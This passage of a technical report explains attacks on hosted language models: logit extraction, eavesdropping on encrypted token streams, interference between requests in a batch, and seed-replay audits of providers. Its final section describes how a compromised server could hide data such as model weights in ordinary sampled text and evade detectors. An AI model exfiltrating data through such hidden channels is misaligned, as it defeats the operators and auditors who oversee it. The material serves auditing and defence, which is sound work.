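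*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) calls this restriction the softmax bottleneck and uses it to estimate that the hidden state of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had about 4,096 numbers. The paper puts the cost of the queries for that model at under $1,000. The length of the hidden state gives competitors a clue to the model's size but doesn't reveal its weights.

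A service that shows only the top few probabilities still leaks information about the other tokens if it accepts a logit bias. A large enough bias brings an unlikely token into the visible list, and the customer can subtract the bias because they know its size. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes services of the time as combining these two features, with OpenAI's as the example.

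The paper also considers a stricter service that accepts a bias but reports no probabilities, and this service still leaks information. In the four-token example, greedy decoding switches from A to B once the bias on B exceeds 0.1, which reveals the gap between their logits. Removing the bias control prevents this leak, but customers use that control to ban or encourage particular words.

Both papers describe services as they were in early 2024, so their results don't show what a particular provider exposes now. For anyone running an open-source engine, what customers can learn depends on which probabilities the engine reports. Customers could learn about the sampler's settings from the adjusted probabilities that vLLM's older sampler reported. vLLM now reports the original probabilities by default, from which customers can learn more about the model.

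### Packet sizes and timing

Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each message, because standard web encryption adds only a small, constant amount to its length. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can therefore see the messages' sizes and arrival times. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct about 27% of the answers they intercepted.

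If the server uses speculative decoding, message sizes still leak information about the answer even when the length of each token is hidden. When the draft model predicts well, the full model accepts several tokens in one step and the server sends them together. When it predicts badly, the server sends only one. Stock phrases are easier to predict than unusual names, so message sizes vary with the content of the answer.

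Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested how much this pattern reveals. They recorded the packet sizes of up to 30 answers to each of 50 medical questions, then trained a classifier to recognise the question from a new recording. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The table shows how often the classifier was right for four kinds of speculative decoding.

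| Method | Where the proposed tokens come from | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | a store of earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | a smaller draft model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | sequences from the model's own earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE, running in vLLM | the full model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

A higher temperature makes repeated answers less alike, which explains the lower accuracy for three of the methods. The eavesdropper also had the advantage of knowing all 50 questions in advance. When the researchers reworded the questions, accuracy fell to 40% at best for REST and about 20% for BiLD and LADE. In another test, they trained the classifier on questions about a separate list of common diseases. It then named a disease with symptoms similar to the real one in 23 to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing. That is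 too unreliable to identify a particular patient's disease, but it still leaks medical information.

The vLLM test ran over the internet, with the client more than 1,500 miles from the server. The researchers identified the question 77.6% of the time from packet sizes and 14.4% of the time from arrival times alone, which fell to 6.4% when they simulated a heavily loaded server. Busy networks and servers disturb packet timing much more than packet size.

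REST can also leak the contents of its store to its own users, who can watch which tokens arrive together. A token that arrives as part of an accepted group must have been in the store. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 distinct sequences this way in three hours. They advise operators to fill such stores only with public data.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out one sensitive topic from general traffic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, repeating each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages and tested them on wordings the classifiers had not seen.

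The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing in this test. In the paper's table, 13 of the 28 models scored at least 98%, although the number in its text is 17. Google's Gemini models scored between 82 and 84%, and Amazon's Nova models between 71 and 78%. Size was usually more revealing than timing. Changing the temperature had no clear effect, perhaps because different wording can prevent a match to one particular answer without changing the broad topic.

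McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they estimate that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile. Their table has no precision figures between 10.5% and 100%, as would be expected if each test included only about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among that many is a rate of about four in 10,000. The eavesdropper would then have about four false alarms for each real conversation about money laundering and only a 20% chance of detecting that conversation, so precision would fall from 100% to about 4%. The researchers advise caution because they extrapolated from a much smaller sample.

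### Defences against eavesdropping

A server can disguise its traffic by padding each message, grouping tokens, or sending dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or tried all three on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was unusually hard to protect. Random padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, grouping five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and dummy packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but doubled or tripled the traffic. For most of the other models they tested, grouping five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. They think padding is probably enough to make current versions of the attack impractical, but warn that better classifiers could change this.

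Wei and colleagues found that padding every message to 1,024 bytes reduced their classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing. It also made the text portion of each message 230 times as large, although total traffic would grow by less because messages also carry other data. Adding up to 48 random bytes added much less data and brought accuracy close to guessing for LADE and BiLD, but left it at 27 to 34% for REST when the eavesdropper knew the questions. Grouping the tokens from 20 steps lowered accuracy to about 10% for LADE and BiLD and 52% for REST, but it makes the text arrive in bursts. Sending the entire answer at once would hide the pattern completely but still reveal the answer's total length.

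McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced defences by August, and Mistral and Microsoft followed in September and October respectively. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. All the published measurements predate these fixes, so they don't show how exposed the same services are today.

Two other timing leaks need different remedies. The total time an answer takes reveals roughly how many tokens it contains, which can give away the language of a translation, for example. The other leak occurs when a server shares cached text between customers. A prompt that gets an unusually fast reply has probably been sent before, so one customer can test guesses about what another has asked. Keeping a separate cache for each customer prevents this, but the server then has to process common prompt openings more often.

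### Interference between requests in a batch

In mixture-of-experts models with capacity limits, one user's text can affect another's answer because each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens from a batch. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, from Google DeepMind, tested whether someone could exploit this. The researchers asked the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B for the sum of 1 and 1. They placed this prompt last in a batch of eight and controlled the other seven. Each expert could accept 38 of the batch's 96 tokens.

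The researchers tried random changes to the seven prompts until one expert was full and could not accept a token from the arithmetic question. The model's most likely answer then changed from "2" to "1". Before the attack, the model gave "2" a probability of only 25.9% and "1" about 20%. The attack failed when each expert could accept at least half the batch, or when the arithmetic question came first. It also fails on Mixtral's standard code, which has no capacity limit, so the researchers had to add one for the experiment. For services that use a limit, they recommend shuffling each batch and giving the experts more spare capacity.

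The same competition can reveal what another user wrote. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* studied a design in which each expert picks the tokens it scores highest. Identical tokens get the same score, so if two compete for an expert's last place, their order in the batch decides which one gets in. Someone who guesses the other user's token correctly can therefore see their own output change when the order is reversed. In a test on the first two layers of Mixtral, modified to use this design, the researchers recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, one letter at a time.

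The test assumed an attacker who had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could have the victim's message processed repeatedly alongside their own. The researchers also limited the guesses to 27 characters and rounded some of the model's weights to make ties more common. Ordinary customers of a public service don't have this control, so the experiment shows that the leak exists in principle but doesn't show that people are at risk from it now.

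The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM both passed the determinism tests described earlier on mixture-of-experts models, which would be unlikely if a capacity limit often took effect in those engines. The tests don't show whether providers that run their own software have such a limit, and a customer would need to see the provider's configuration to rule one out.

Requests can also affect each other's results without a capacity limit, through the shared 8-bit scales and the SGLang sampling fault described earlier. The studies above describe no attack that exploits either problem, but because of both, customers can't assume that their results depend only on their own requests.

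### Seeds and probabilities help both sides

An auditor who has the seed can recompute each random draw, but an outsider who has it can also learn more from each token. In the earlier Gumbel-max example, the sampler chose B even though the noise added 0.37 to B's logit and 1.50 to C's. Anyone who knows the noise can conclude that B's original logit was at least 1.13 higher than C's (the true gap was 1.4). Each token a service emits gives a lower bound like this for every other token in the vocabulary, so publishing seeds could reveal a lot about the logits even if the service never reports a probability.

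Reproducible answers may also be easier to recognise from their packets. Wei and colleagues' classifier did better at low temperatures because repeated answers were more alike. If a server used the same seed for everyone, a repeated prompt would produce exactly the same text and often the same pattern of packet sizes, which an eavesdropper with access to the service could record in advance. Wei and colleagues didn't test this case. Giving each request its own unpredictable seed avoids the problem and still allows an audit if the server records each seed.

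Honest customers can also use the methods for extracting secrets. Someone who can estimate top-p from a service's answers can check whether the provider uses the value it advertises. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the structure of a model's probabilities can reveal certain kinds of updates and which model produced an output. If a provider stops returning probabilities to protect its model, customers also lose a way to detect changes to it.

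Some defences are therefore much better for auditing than others. Padding and grouping change only how the text is sent, so a verifier can still check every token. Replacing a tenth of the tokens at random hides the settings, but it also departs from the declared procedure. An honest provider would then fail a token-by-token check, and a real sampler fault could be mistaken for part of the defence. If the provider generated the replacements from a recorded seed, an auditor could account for them, but only by learning the secret the defence was meant to protect.

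A provider can avoid much of the conflict by restricting who sees the record. It can commit to a seed before the request arrives, keep the seed and probabilities private, and later disclose them to an auditor for a sample of requests. Other customers and competitors would learn nothing from the record, but they would have to trust the auditor's result because they could not repeat the check.

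## How does replaying with the same seed check the tokens?

A verifier who has a model's weights and the seed for a request can work out which token the declared sampler should have chosen at each position, then compare it with the token the customer received. Karvonen and colleagues turned this idea into a test called Token-DiFR ("token divergence from reference"). Unlike the hash comparison that Alves and colleagues use, it still works when the provider's logits differ slightly from the verifier's. If the verifier's token differs from the customer's, the test measures whether the choice was close enough for rounding to explain the difference.

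### Scoring a token

The test starts from a specification of the model weights, numerical precision, sampler settings and seed the provider should have used. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in one prefill pass to get the logits at each position. Because each set of logits is based on the tokens the provider sent, one early difference doesn't make the rest of the answer look wrong.

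The verifier then applies the declared filters and regenerates the Gumbel noise from the seed. For each remaining token i, with logit zᵢ and noise gᵢ, the sum is

sᵢ = zᵢ + T · gᵢ

This is the earlier Gumbel-max formula multiplied by the temperature, so the same token wins. The score of the token the provider claims to have drawn is the gap between the largest sum and that token's own sum:

score = s_best − s_claimed

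The table works this out at T = 1 for the four-token example, with a new set of noise values.

| Token | Logit | Noise | Sum | Score if claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 3.4 |

The verifier's replay produces B, so a provider that sent B scores 0. If the provider sent A, its logit for A, relative to B, must have been at least 0.2 higher than the verifier's. Cooper and colleagues measured a median shift of 0.063 between GPU types in BF16, so a shift of 0.2 would be large but possible. For rounding to explain C, it would have to cause a shift of 2.2.

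Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) give a general limit in *Gumbel Substitution*. Two parties with the same noise can pick different tokens only if the two highest sums differ by less than twice the largest difference between the parties' logits for any one token.

This limit assumes that the provider and the verifier choose from the same tokens, but filters can break that assumption. Near the top-p cutoff, rounding may lead the provider to keep a token that the verifier removes. If the provider samples that token, its score is infinite. This happened to between 1 and 12 tokens per 10,000 in the honest vLLM runs that Karvonen and colleagues tested. The verifier therefore clips each score at a maximum so that one such token cannot decide the result.

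A single token provides little evidence, so the verifier averages the clipped scores over a batch of tokens and compares the average with a threshold. The verifier sets the threshold by scoring text from trusted machines in the same way and choosing a level that few honest batches exceed. At a false positive rate of 1%, about ten of every 1,000 honest batches should be falsely flagged.

The clipping level also affects how many tokens are needed, and a good choice could reduce that number by a factor of more than five. Karvonen and colleagues found that clipping at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores generally worked well for detecting quantization, while the 99.999th percentile was better for rare bugs.

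This test can expose the altered sampler that subtracts 0.2 from A's logit, which comparing hashes failed to detect. With the logits in the table, the edit lowers A's probability from 45.9% to 41.0%, so about 5% of draws at this position change from A to another token. Each of those tokens has a score of at most 0.2 and would not look suspicious alone, but over many similar positions there would be far more mismatches than honest machines usually produce.

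### Samplers that draw one random number

Inverse-transform sampling needs a different score because it draws a single number u and picks the token whose interval contains it. Karvonen and colleagues calculate how likely a slightly disturbed u would be to land in the claimed token's interval. If the interval runs from a to b, the score is

log[Φ((b − u) / σ) − Φ((a − u) / σ) + ε]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the typical size of the numerical noise, and ε is a tiny number that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. A higher value means a more plausible token, the reverse of the Gumbel score.

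In the earlier example, u was 0.46, and the boundary between A and B was at 0.459. If σ is 0.01, the disturbed number has about a 46% chance of landing in A's interval and a 54% chance of landing in B's, so the verifier should accept either token. C's interval starts at 0.875, which is too far away for noise of that size to reach.

Inverse-transform sampling also produces more mismatches than Gumbel-max when the sampler is honest, because its boundaries shift easily. Fanucci and El Hassani compared the two methods at positions where no token had a probability of 99% or more. With the models' output layers running in BF16, an honest sampler and the verifier disagreed on 3.7% of tokens under inverse-transform sampling and 1.6% under Gumbel-max. An earlier version of their check used inverse-transform sampling and rejected 55 of 64 groups of honestly sampled answers to one type of prompt.

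For samplers with no convenient formula, Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simulation. The verifier adds random noise to the logits, runs the sampler perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often it returns the claimed token. This works with any sampling method but can't distinguish one very unlikely token from another.

### What the test detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each model, they generated answers to 2,000 chat prompts under nine configurations, with up to 512 tokens per answer. They report about a million tokens per configuration, but their tables show between roughly 380,000 and 810,000.

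The reference configuration ran vLLM on an H200 GPU in BF16, with a fixed seed, temperature 1, top-p 0.95 and top-k 50. Four other configurations also counted as honest. Three switched to A100 GPUs, split the model across four GPUs, or did both, and the fourth replaced vLLM with Hugging Face's software. The four faulty configurations each changed one thing: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit key-value cache, the wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1.

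The researchers report that in most honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched when the provider and verifier shared a seed. The match rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B was lower, at 97% on a single A100 and 95% with Hugging Face's software. A high match rate is weaker evidence than it may appear, because models often assign almost all the probability to one next token. Even with the wrong seed, 76 to 85% of tokens matched, and 92 to 93% matched with 4-bit weights.

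The seed matters most when the model is unsure. *Break Step* (2026), a paper about training models repeatedly on generated text, independently reconstructed vLLM's seeded draws for two small models. The correct seed recovered 98% of all tokens and at least 97% of those that were not the model's top choice. A different seed recovered about 4% of the tokens that were not the top choice.

The next table gives the detection results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The first number in each cell is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The second number is the AUC restricted to thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, scaled so that guessing again gives about 0.5.

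| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.832 / 0.537 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.528 / 0.499 |
| 300 | 0.999 / 0.977 | 0.922 / 0.587 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.556 / 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.718 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.624 / 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.930 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.702 / 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.769 / 0.498 |

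The paper's best-known result, that its test detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, uses the unrestricted score. The restricted score is more useful to an auditor who can tolerate few false alarms. Under its usual formula, a score of 0.977 means that the test catches about 95% of faulty batches on average across the permitted thresholds. For the 8-bit cache, the same calculation gives about 44% at 1,000 tokens and 86% at 3,000.

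Detecting an 8-bit cache typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens across the three models. Most answers are shorter than that, so the verifier has to combine several, and the result applies to the whole batch. It doesn't show which answers came from the faulty configuration, or whether all of them did.

The verifier can find a fault that affects every request by checking only a sample of the traffic. Because prefill is much faster than decode, replaying 1% of a service's output would take roughly 0.2 to 0.3% of the computing time spent generating all of it.

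### When honest machines look worse than faulty ones

The table also shows that the test couldn't reliably detect the change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even with 10,000 tokens. Its restricted score of 0.498 is what the usual formula gives when a test catches no faulty batches.

The change had little effect on which tokens won. At temperature 1.1, the four sums in the worked example become 2.33, 2.56, 0.28 and −0.89, so B still wins. In the experiment, 99% of the tokens generated at the wrong temperature matched the verifier's choice, compared with 97% of the tokens from the honest A100, because changing the GPU disturbed the logits more. The researchers had included the A100's output in their honest pool, so the threshold had to allow differences larger than those the fault caused.

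The same problem arose with a simulated bug. For 1% of tokens, the faulty sampler ignored the logits and chose at random from the k most likely tokens, with k set to 2 or 32. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama-3.1-8B with modest batch sizes, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it could not distinguish the k = 2 bug from honest output. Half of those random choices would have been the model's top token, so the bug changed fewer than 1% of tokens, and the faulty run matched the verifier more often than the honest A100 run did.

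Averaging is a poor way to find a rare bug because many harmless near ties can outweigh a few serious errors. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tried setting every score below the 99.99th percentile of honest scores to zero. An honest batch of 10,000 tokens should contain about one score above that level. With this change, the test perfectly separated the k = 2 bug from honest output at 10,000 tokens. Part of the signal probably came from tokens that the declared filters should have removed. Such tokens made up 31 in every 10,000 in the buggy run, compared with at most 12 in the honest vLLM runs. The researchers suggest that this kind of scoring should also help with the temperature change, but their experiment covers only the bug.

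Hugging Face's software caused a larger problem because its average score on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for vLLM with 4-bit weights. The researchers judged this difference too large to count as benign noise and left those runs out of the main results for that model. When they included the runs, the 8-bit cache also became hard to distinguish from honest output, although 4-bit weights remained easy to detect.

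They don't know whether the model's design or the software caused these differences. Both 8-billion-parameter models gave nearly the same results on every honest setup. Using the same GPU type, number of GPUs and software for generation and checking raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's match rate to about 99.9%, and the test then detected even the small temperature change within a few thousand tokens.

Which machines the verifier counts as honest therefore largely determines which faults the test can find. Each noisy setup it accepts also gives a dishonest provider more room to deviate. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler method than collecting output from many machines. The verifier runs one reference machine with a small deliberate change, such as an 8-bit cache, and accepts anything that diverges less than that. This makes the tolerance explicit, but someone still has to choose it.

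### Why cross-entropy is easier to deceive

Cross-entropy is a simpler check that needs no seed. The verifier averages −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the trusted model gives each token. In the four-token example, A scores 0.78, B 0.88 and C 2.28, whatever the random draw was. A degraded model tends to choose tokens to which the trusted model gives lower probabilities, which raises the average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was about 0.50 in the reference run and 0.56 with 4-bit weights.

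A provider can hide the increase by lowering the temperature, which makes the degraded model choose likely tokens more often. Karvonen and colleagues ran the 4-bit model at temperature 0.89 and the model with an 8-bit cache at 0.96. Detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the faults, because the seed determines which token should be chosen, and lowering the temperature doesn't make the mismatched tokens match. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average Token-DiFR score for the 4-bit model rose from 0.04 to 0.05.

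The comparison somewhat understates what cross-entropy can detect. The lower temperature reduced the 4-bit Llama model's average to 0.46, noticeably below the honest level, but the researchers' detectors flagged only high values. A detector that also flagged low values could probably have caught this attack with enough tokens. The provider could respond by choosing a temperature somewhat closer to 1, so that the average matched the honest one, which would defeat both versions of the check.

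Cross-entropy also depends on the subject of the text. A correct model has a much lower cross-entropy when counting upwards than when listing random numbers. For some faults, including quantization, cross-entropy needed about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR. But it detected the temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the averaged Token-DiFR score could not, and it did better on the k = 32 bug. Both scores use the same logits, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend calculating both and setting a separate threshold for each.

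### Testing providers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the noise term disappears and the score is the largest logit minus the logit of the claimed token. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run this test without the provider's help.

Karvonen and colleagues tried it in November 2025 on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each and compared the scores with those of their own BF16, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Groq's score fell between those of the plain BF16 model and one with an 8-bit cache, consistent with the near-BF16 service it advertised. SiliconFlow's score was close to that of the 8-bit model it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more from the reference.

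Those higher scores don't prove that the three companies served worse models. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template with a different system prompt (the instructions placed before a user's message), so their models received different input. The researchers think this explains much of the difference in scores, but they didn't measure how much. They give no specific cause for Hyperbolic's score.

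A software package called *token-difr* makes such tests cheap. It sends prompts to a provider through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies, and checks the answers against the same model at another provider, Fireworks. A typical audit covers 20,000 tokens and costs less than two cents. The package's documentation reports that match rates are generally at least 95%, and gives rough figures for what can lower them:

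| Cause | Typical fall in match rate |
|---|---|
| A substantially different model | 20 percentage points or more |
| A different system prompt | 5–20 points |
| A different prompt format | 1–5 points |
| 8-bit instead of BF16 weights | 1–3 points |
| Converting the text back into tokens | 1–3 points |

The last cause arises because most services return text without token numbers, and the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. A two-point drop could come from 8-bit weights or just from converting the text back into tokens. Providers can remove this uncertainty by returning the token numbers, and match rates then often exceed 98%. This kind of audit also assumes that Fireworks is serving the right model, so the documentation suggests checking Fireworks against the developer's own service or a local copy.

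Even the developer's own service may not use the obvious settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by TokenRhythm Technologies of ways to audit a service from its text alone, mentions one developer's endpoint that applied a presence penalty of about 1.5. A verifier who didn't know about the penalty would find mismatches in honest text. The study also excluded ten endpoints that used weights of about 4 bits, added their own system prompts, or ignored the requested temperature. An auditor who requests greedy output from a service that ignores the temperature setting may not get it.

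A dishonest provider could also cheat selectively, since it can see each request's temperature. If it used the full model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else, a temperature-zero audit would never detect the substitution. These audits are useful for finding accidental mistakes, but they provide little evidence of how a provider with a motive to cheat handles ordinary traffic.

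### Replaying ordinary traffic

To check requests at other temperatures, the verifier needs the seed behind each answer. In the version of their paper listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Karvonen and colleagues emphasise that recorded seeds let a verifier check any logged request afterwards. If the verifier chooses which requests to check after the answers are generated, the provider can't know in advance which ones to generate honestly. This works only if the log is complete and the provider fixed the seeds in advance.

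The verifier also needs the exact rule that turns a seed into noise. Finding this rule in vLLM's public code is practical because the core sampling logic is only a few dozen lines long. According to *Break Step*, vLLM 0.10.2 creates a separate random-number generator for each seeded request and draws a new set of values at every step. A verifier who starts one step late will have the wrong noise at every position.

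Providers don't all interpret seeds in the same way, so *token-difr* supports audits of them only at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that companies serving open-weight models either share their sampling code or offer a standard sampler, such as vLLM's, alongside their own.

An auditor should avoid giving every request the same seed, because the answers are then not independent. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) measured this with multiple-choice questions. When all the questions in a run shared a seed, the noise pushed the answers towards the same letters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shares of A, B, C and D varied from run to run 11.8 times as much as they would have if the answers had been unrelated. With independent draws, the ratio was 1.03. Each answer still followed the model's probabilities, so a test of single answers would not detect the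 problem.

Access to the weights is a harder requirement to meet. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so they can't perform the replay, however much the provider tells them about its sampler. The developer can still run the replay internally to look for bugs or tampering, or give the weights to an auditor it trusts. Activation-DiFR, a companion method that compares the network's internal values, needs far fewer tokens and no seed, but it also requires the weights and doesn't check the sampler.

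### Paying for tokens that match

Fanucci and El Hassani describe seed replay in regular use on Reliquary, a network where payment depends on the check. Reliquary trains a 9-billion-parameter model on answers from independent operators, who use their own GPUs and could save money by running a lower-quality copy of the model. Its coordinator sets the noise for every token in advance, using a hash of a secret value, the prompt, the model version, the answer's number and the token's position. The noise is bit-for-bit identical on an A100, an RTX 4090, an H100 and a CPU.

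The trainer has to compute the logits anyway, so finding the token that should have won costs almost nothing extra. Operators receive payment only for tokens that match. The trainer excludes an answer if fewer than 90% of its uncertain tokens match, or if any token has a score above 8. (A token counts as uncertain if the model gave no candidate a probability of 99% or more.)

In laboratory tests, honest operators with five types of GPU had match rates of about 98.6%, within 0.06 percentage points of one another. The rate was between 96.3 and 97.0% with 8-bit weights and about 85.5% with 4-bit weights. The 90% minimum is necessary because losing payment for mismatches doesn't deter operators enough. Without a minimum, an operator using 4-bit weights on an RTX 3090 would have produced 59% more paid tokens per second.

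For single answers, the match rate distinguished 8-bit weights from honest output with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.997, but only 0.82 to 0.86 with inverse-transform sampling. An 8-bit cache was nearly impossible to detect, with an AUC of 0.55. Karvonen and colleagues detected one by combining thousands of tokens and measuring the size of each gap. Reliquary's figure comes from a different model, covers one answer at a time, and uses only the share of matching tokens, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

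Over 11 days, the network used 15.75 billion tokens from 161 operator accounts, and the average match rate was 97.9%. The people who run the network reported these figures, and the paper includes no outside confirmation. The results suggest that the method can tolerate varied hardware when one party controls the noise and requires a particular sampler.

The project's first version tracked a token's position by counting how many times the sampler had run. When a GPU ran short of memory, vLLM paused a request and reset the count, so the noise no longer lined up with the text. Honest operators with smaller GPUs lost money because of these false alarms. A sudden drop in the match rate can therefore come from an error in the audit's own record-keeping.

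Fanucci and El Hassani don't claim that their check stops every dishonest operator. An operator can replace a few tokens in each answer and stay within the limits. The operator also receives the noise for the whole answer at the start, so it could choose early tokens with the later draws in mind. Revealing each position's noise only after the operator commits to the earlier tokens would prevent this, but the operator would then have to communicate with the coordinator throughout the answer. Rinberg and colleagues use the same kind of replay to calculate how much information could be hidden in the token choices that replay still allows.

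### Speculative decoding

Reliquary turns off speculative decoding, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't test it. Ordinary replay doesn't apply to speculative decoding because the sampler uses the random numbers differently depending on whether it accepts a proposed token, replaces it, or draws an extra one after accepting all the proposals.

Karvonen and colleagues outline a solution in which the server records which of the three methods produced each token. The verifier then runs the full model and the draft model over the finished text and calculates how plausible each token is under the recorded method. The check should still take little compute, but the verifier would need a copy of the draft model and the exact acceptance rule. Different forms of speculative decoding would need different checks.

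The researchers said they left this out partly because vLLM 0.10 did not support it. That reason no longer applies. *Adaptive Verification in vLLM* (vLLM, 2026) describes a mode that sets, at each step, how many of the proposed tokens the full model should check. Because this number can change during an answer, a verifier would probably need a record of it for every step to reconstruct which random numbers the sampler used.

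## How much could a compromised server hide in ordinary text?

Replay has to tolerate some mismatches because even uncompromised machines round differently. An attacker who controls the server could use that tolerance to smuggle out data, such as the model's weights. The operator can't prevent this by disconnecting the server, because it has to send text to customers. Hiding a message in something that looks ordinary is called steganography, and the amount of data it can carry depends on how many different texts the attacker could choose from without anyone noticing.

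### Each choice of token can carry information

If a receiver knows which tokens a sender could have picked, the sender's choice can carry information. A free choice between two tokens carries at most one bit, and a free choice from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17. But a sender who picked freely from the whole vocabulary would produce gibberish. To keep the text looking normal, the sender has to pick each token about as often as the model would, which limits the information to the entropy of the model's probabilities:

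H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In the four-token example, the probabilities 0.459, 0.415, 0.102 and 0.023 contribute about 0.516, 0.526, 0.337 and 0.125 bits, which add up to a limit of 1.5 bits. At temperature 2, the limit rises to 1.8 bits. If A had a probability of 99% and the others shared the rest equally, the limit would be only 0.1 bits.

The same limit applies to whole answers. Rinberg and colleagues use a theorem by Claude Shannon to show that no method can reliably deliver a random message with more bits than the entropy of the texts that carry it.

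Most chat text is fairly predictable. Karvonen and colleagues measured a cross-entropy of 0.50 nats per token for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 0.72 bits. At that rate, a 500-token answer could hide at most about 360 bits, or 45 bytes. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so leaking it this way would take about 11 trillion tokens.

### Why the text alone cannot rule out a hidden message

A sampler needs random numbers, and a reader can't see where they came from. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that a sampler can use a secret key to leave a mark that someone with the key can find and nobody else can feasibly detect. Undetectable here means that a tester without the key has only a negligible chance of telling the marked sampler from the original, even if the tester can send any prompts, choose each one after seeing the earlier answers,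 and compare the results with the original model.

The result depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It also assumes that the tester has limited computing time. A tester with unlimited time could try every key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

The answer must also contain enough randomness, because if a model almost always gives the same answer to a question, repeated tests would soon reveal any change. The randomness needed to find the mark grows with the square root of the text's length. In the conference version of the paper, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024) explain that the randomness in natural text grows roughly in proportion to its length, so long answers can carry the mark even though very short ones can't.

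A mark of this kind conveys only one bit, which is whether the mark is present. Rinberg and colleagues report that each mark often needs about 128 bits of randomness, which would take nearly 180 tokens at Llama-3.1-8B's rate. A sender and receiver who can both compute the model's probabilities can convey much more, close to the entropy limit.

A 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn covers longer messages. It shows that for any efficient check of the text, there is a hiding method whose output the check flags barely more often than it flags honest text. That method may take an impractical amount of computing, so the theorem limits what a check can guarantee but doesn't supply a ready-made attack.

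An auditor can't conclude that a service's sampler is uncompromised just because its outputs have exactly the right statistics. Simpler hiding methods can also evade detectors in practice. In a small test in *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026), rewriting every answer prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 hidden messages, but rewriting only the answers flagged by a detector with few false alarms prevented full recovery of only one.

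Replay avoids this limit. If a sampler secretly uses its own random numbers, its text may look normal to a reader, but to the verifier it looks like text generated with the wrong seed, which Karvonen and colleagues' test caught easily.

### Watermarks use the same freedom openly

Providers can also use a keyed sampler legitimately, to make their models' text recognisable later. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is a public example. It watermarks text by changing how the sampler picks tokens, so the provider doesn't have to retrain the model.

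Watermarks differ in how much they disturb the text. According to Christ and colleagues, a 2023 scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues noticeably changes the probabilities of different texts. Scott Aaronson's method avoids this only if no two answers share a token sequence of a certain length. Christ and colleagues' own scheme has no such restriction.

A declared watermark doesn't breach decoding integrity, because it is part of the stated procedure. But the verifier has to apply it during replay, and Rinberg and colleagues note that this may require giving the verification server the watermark's private key. If the provider doesn't declare the watermark, honest text could fail the check in the same way as text from a compromised sampler.

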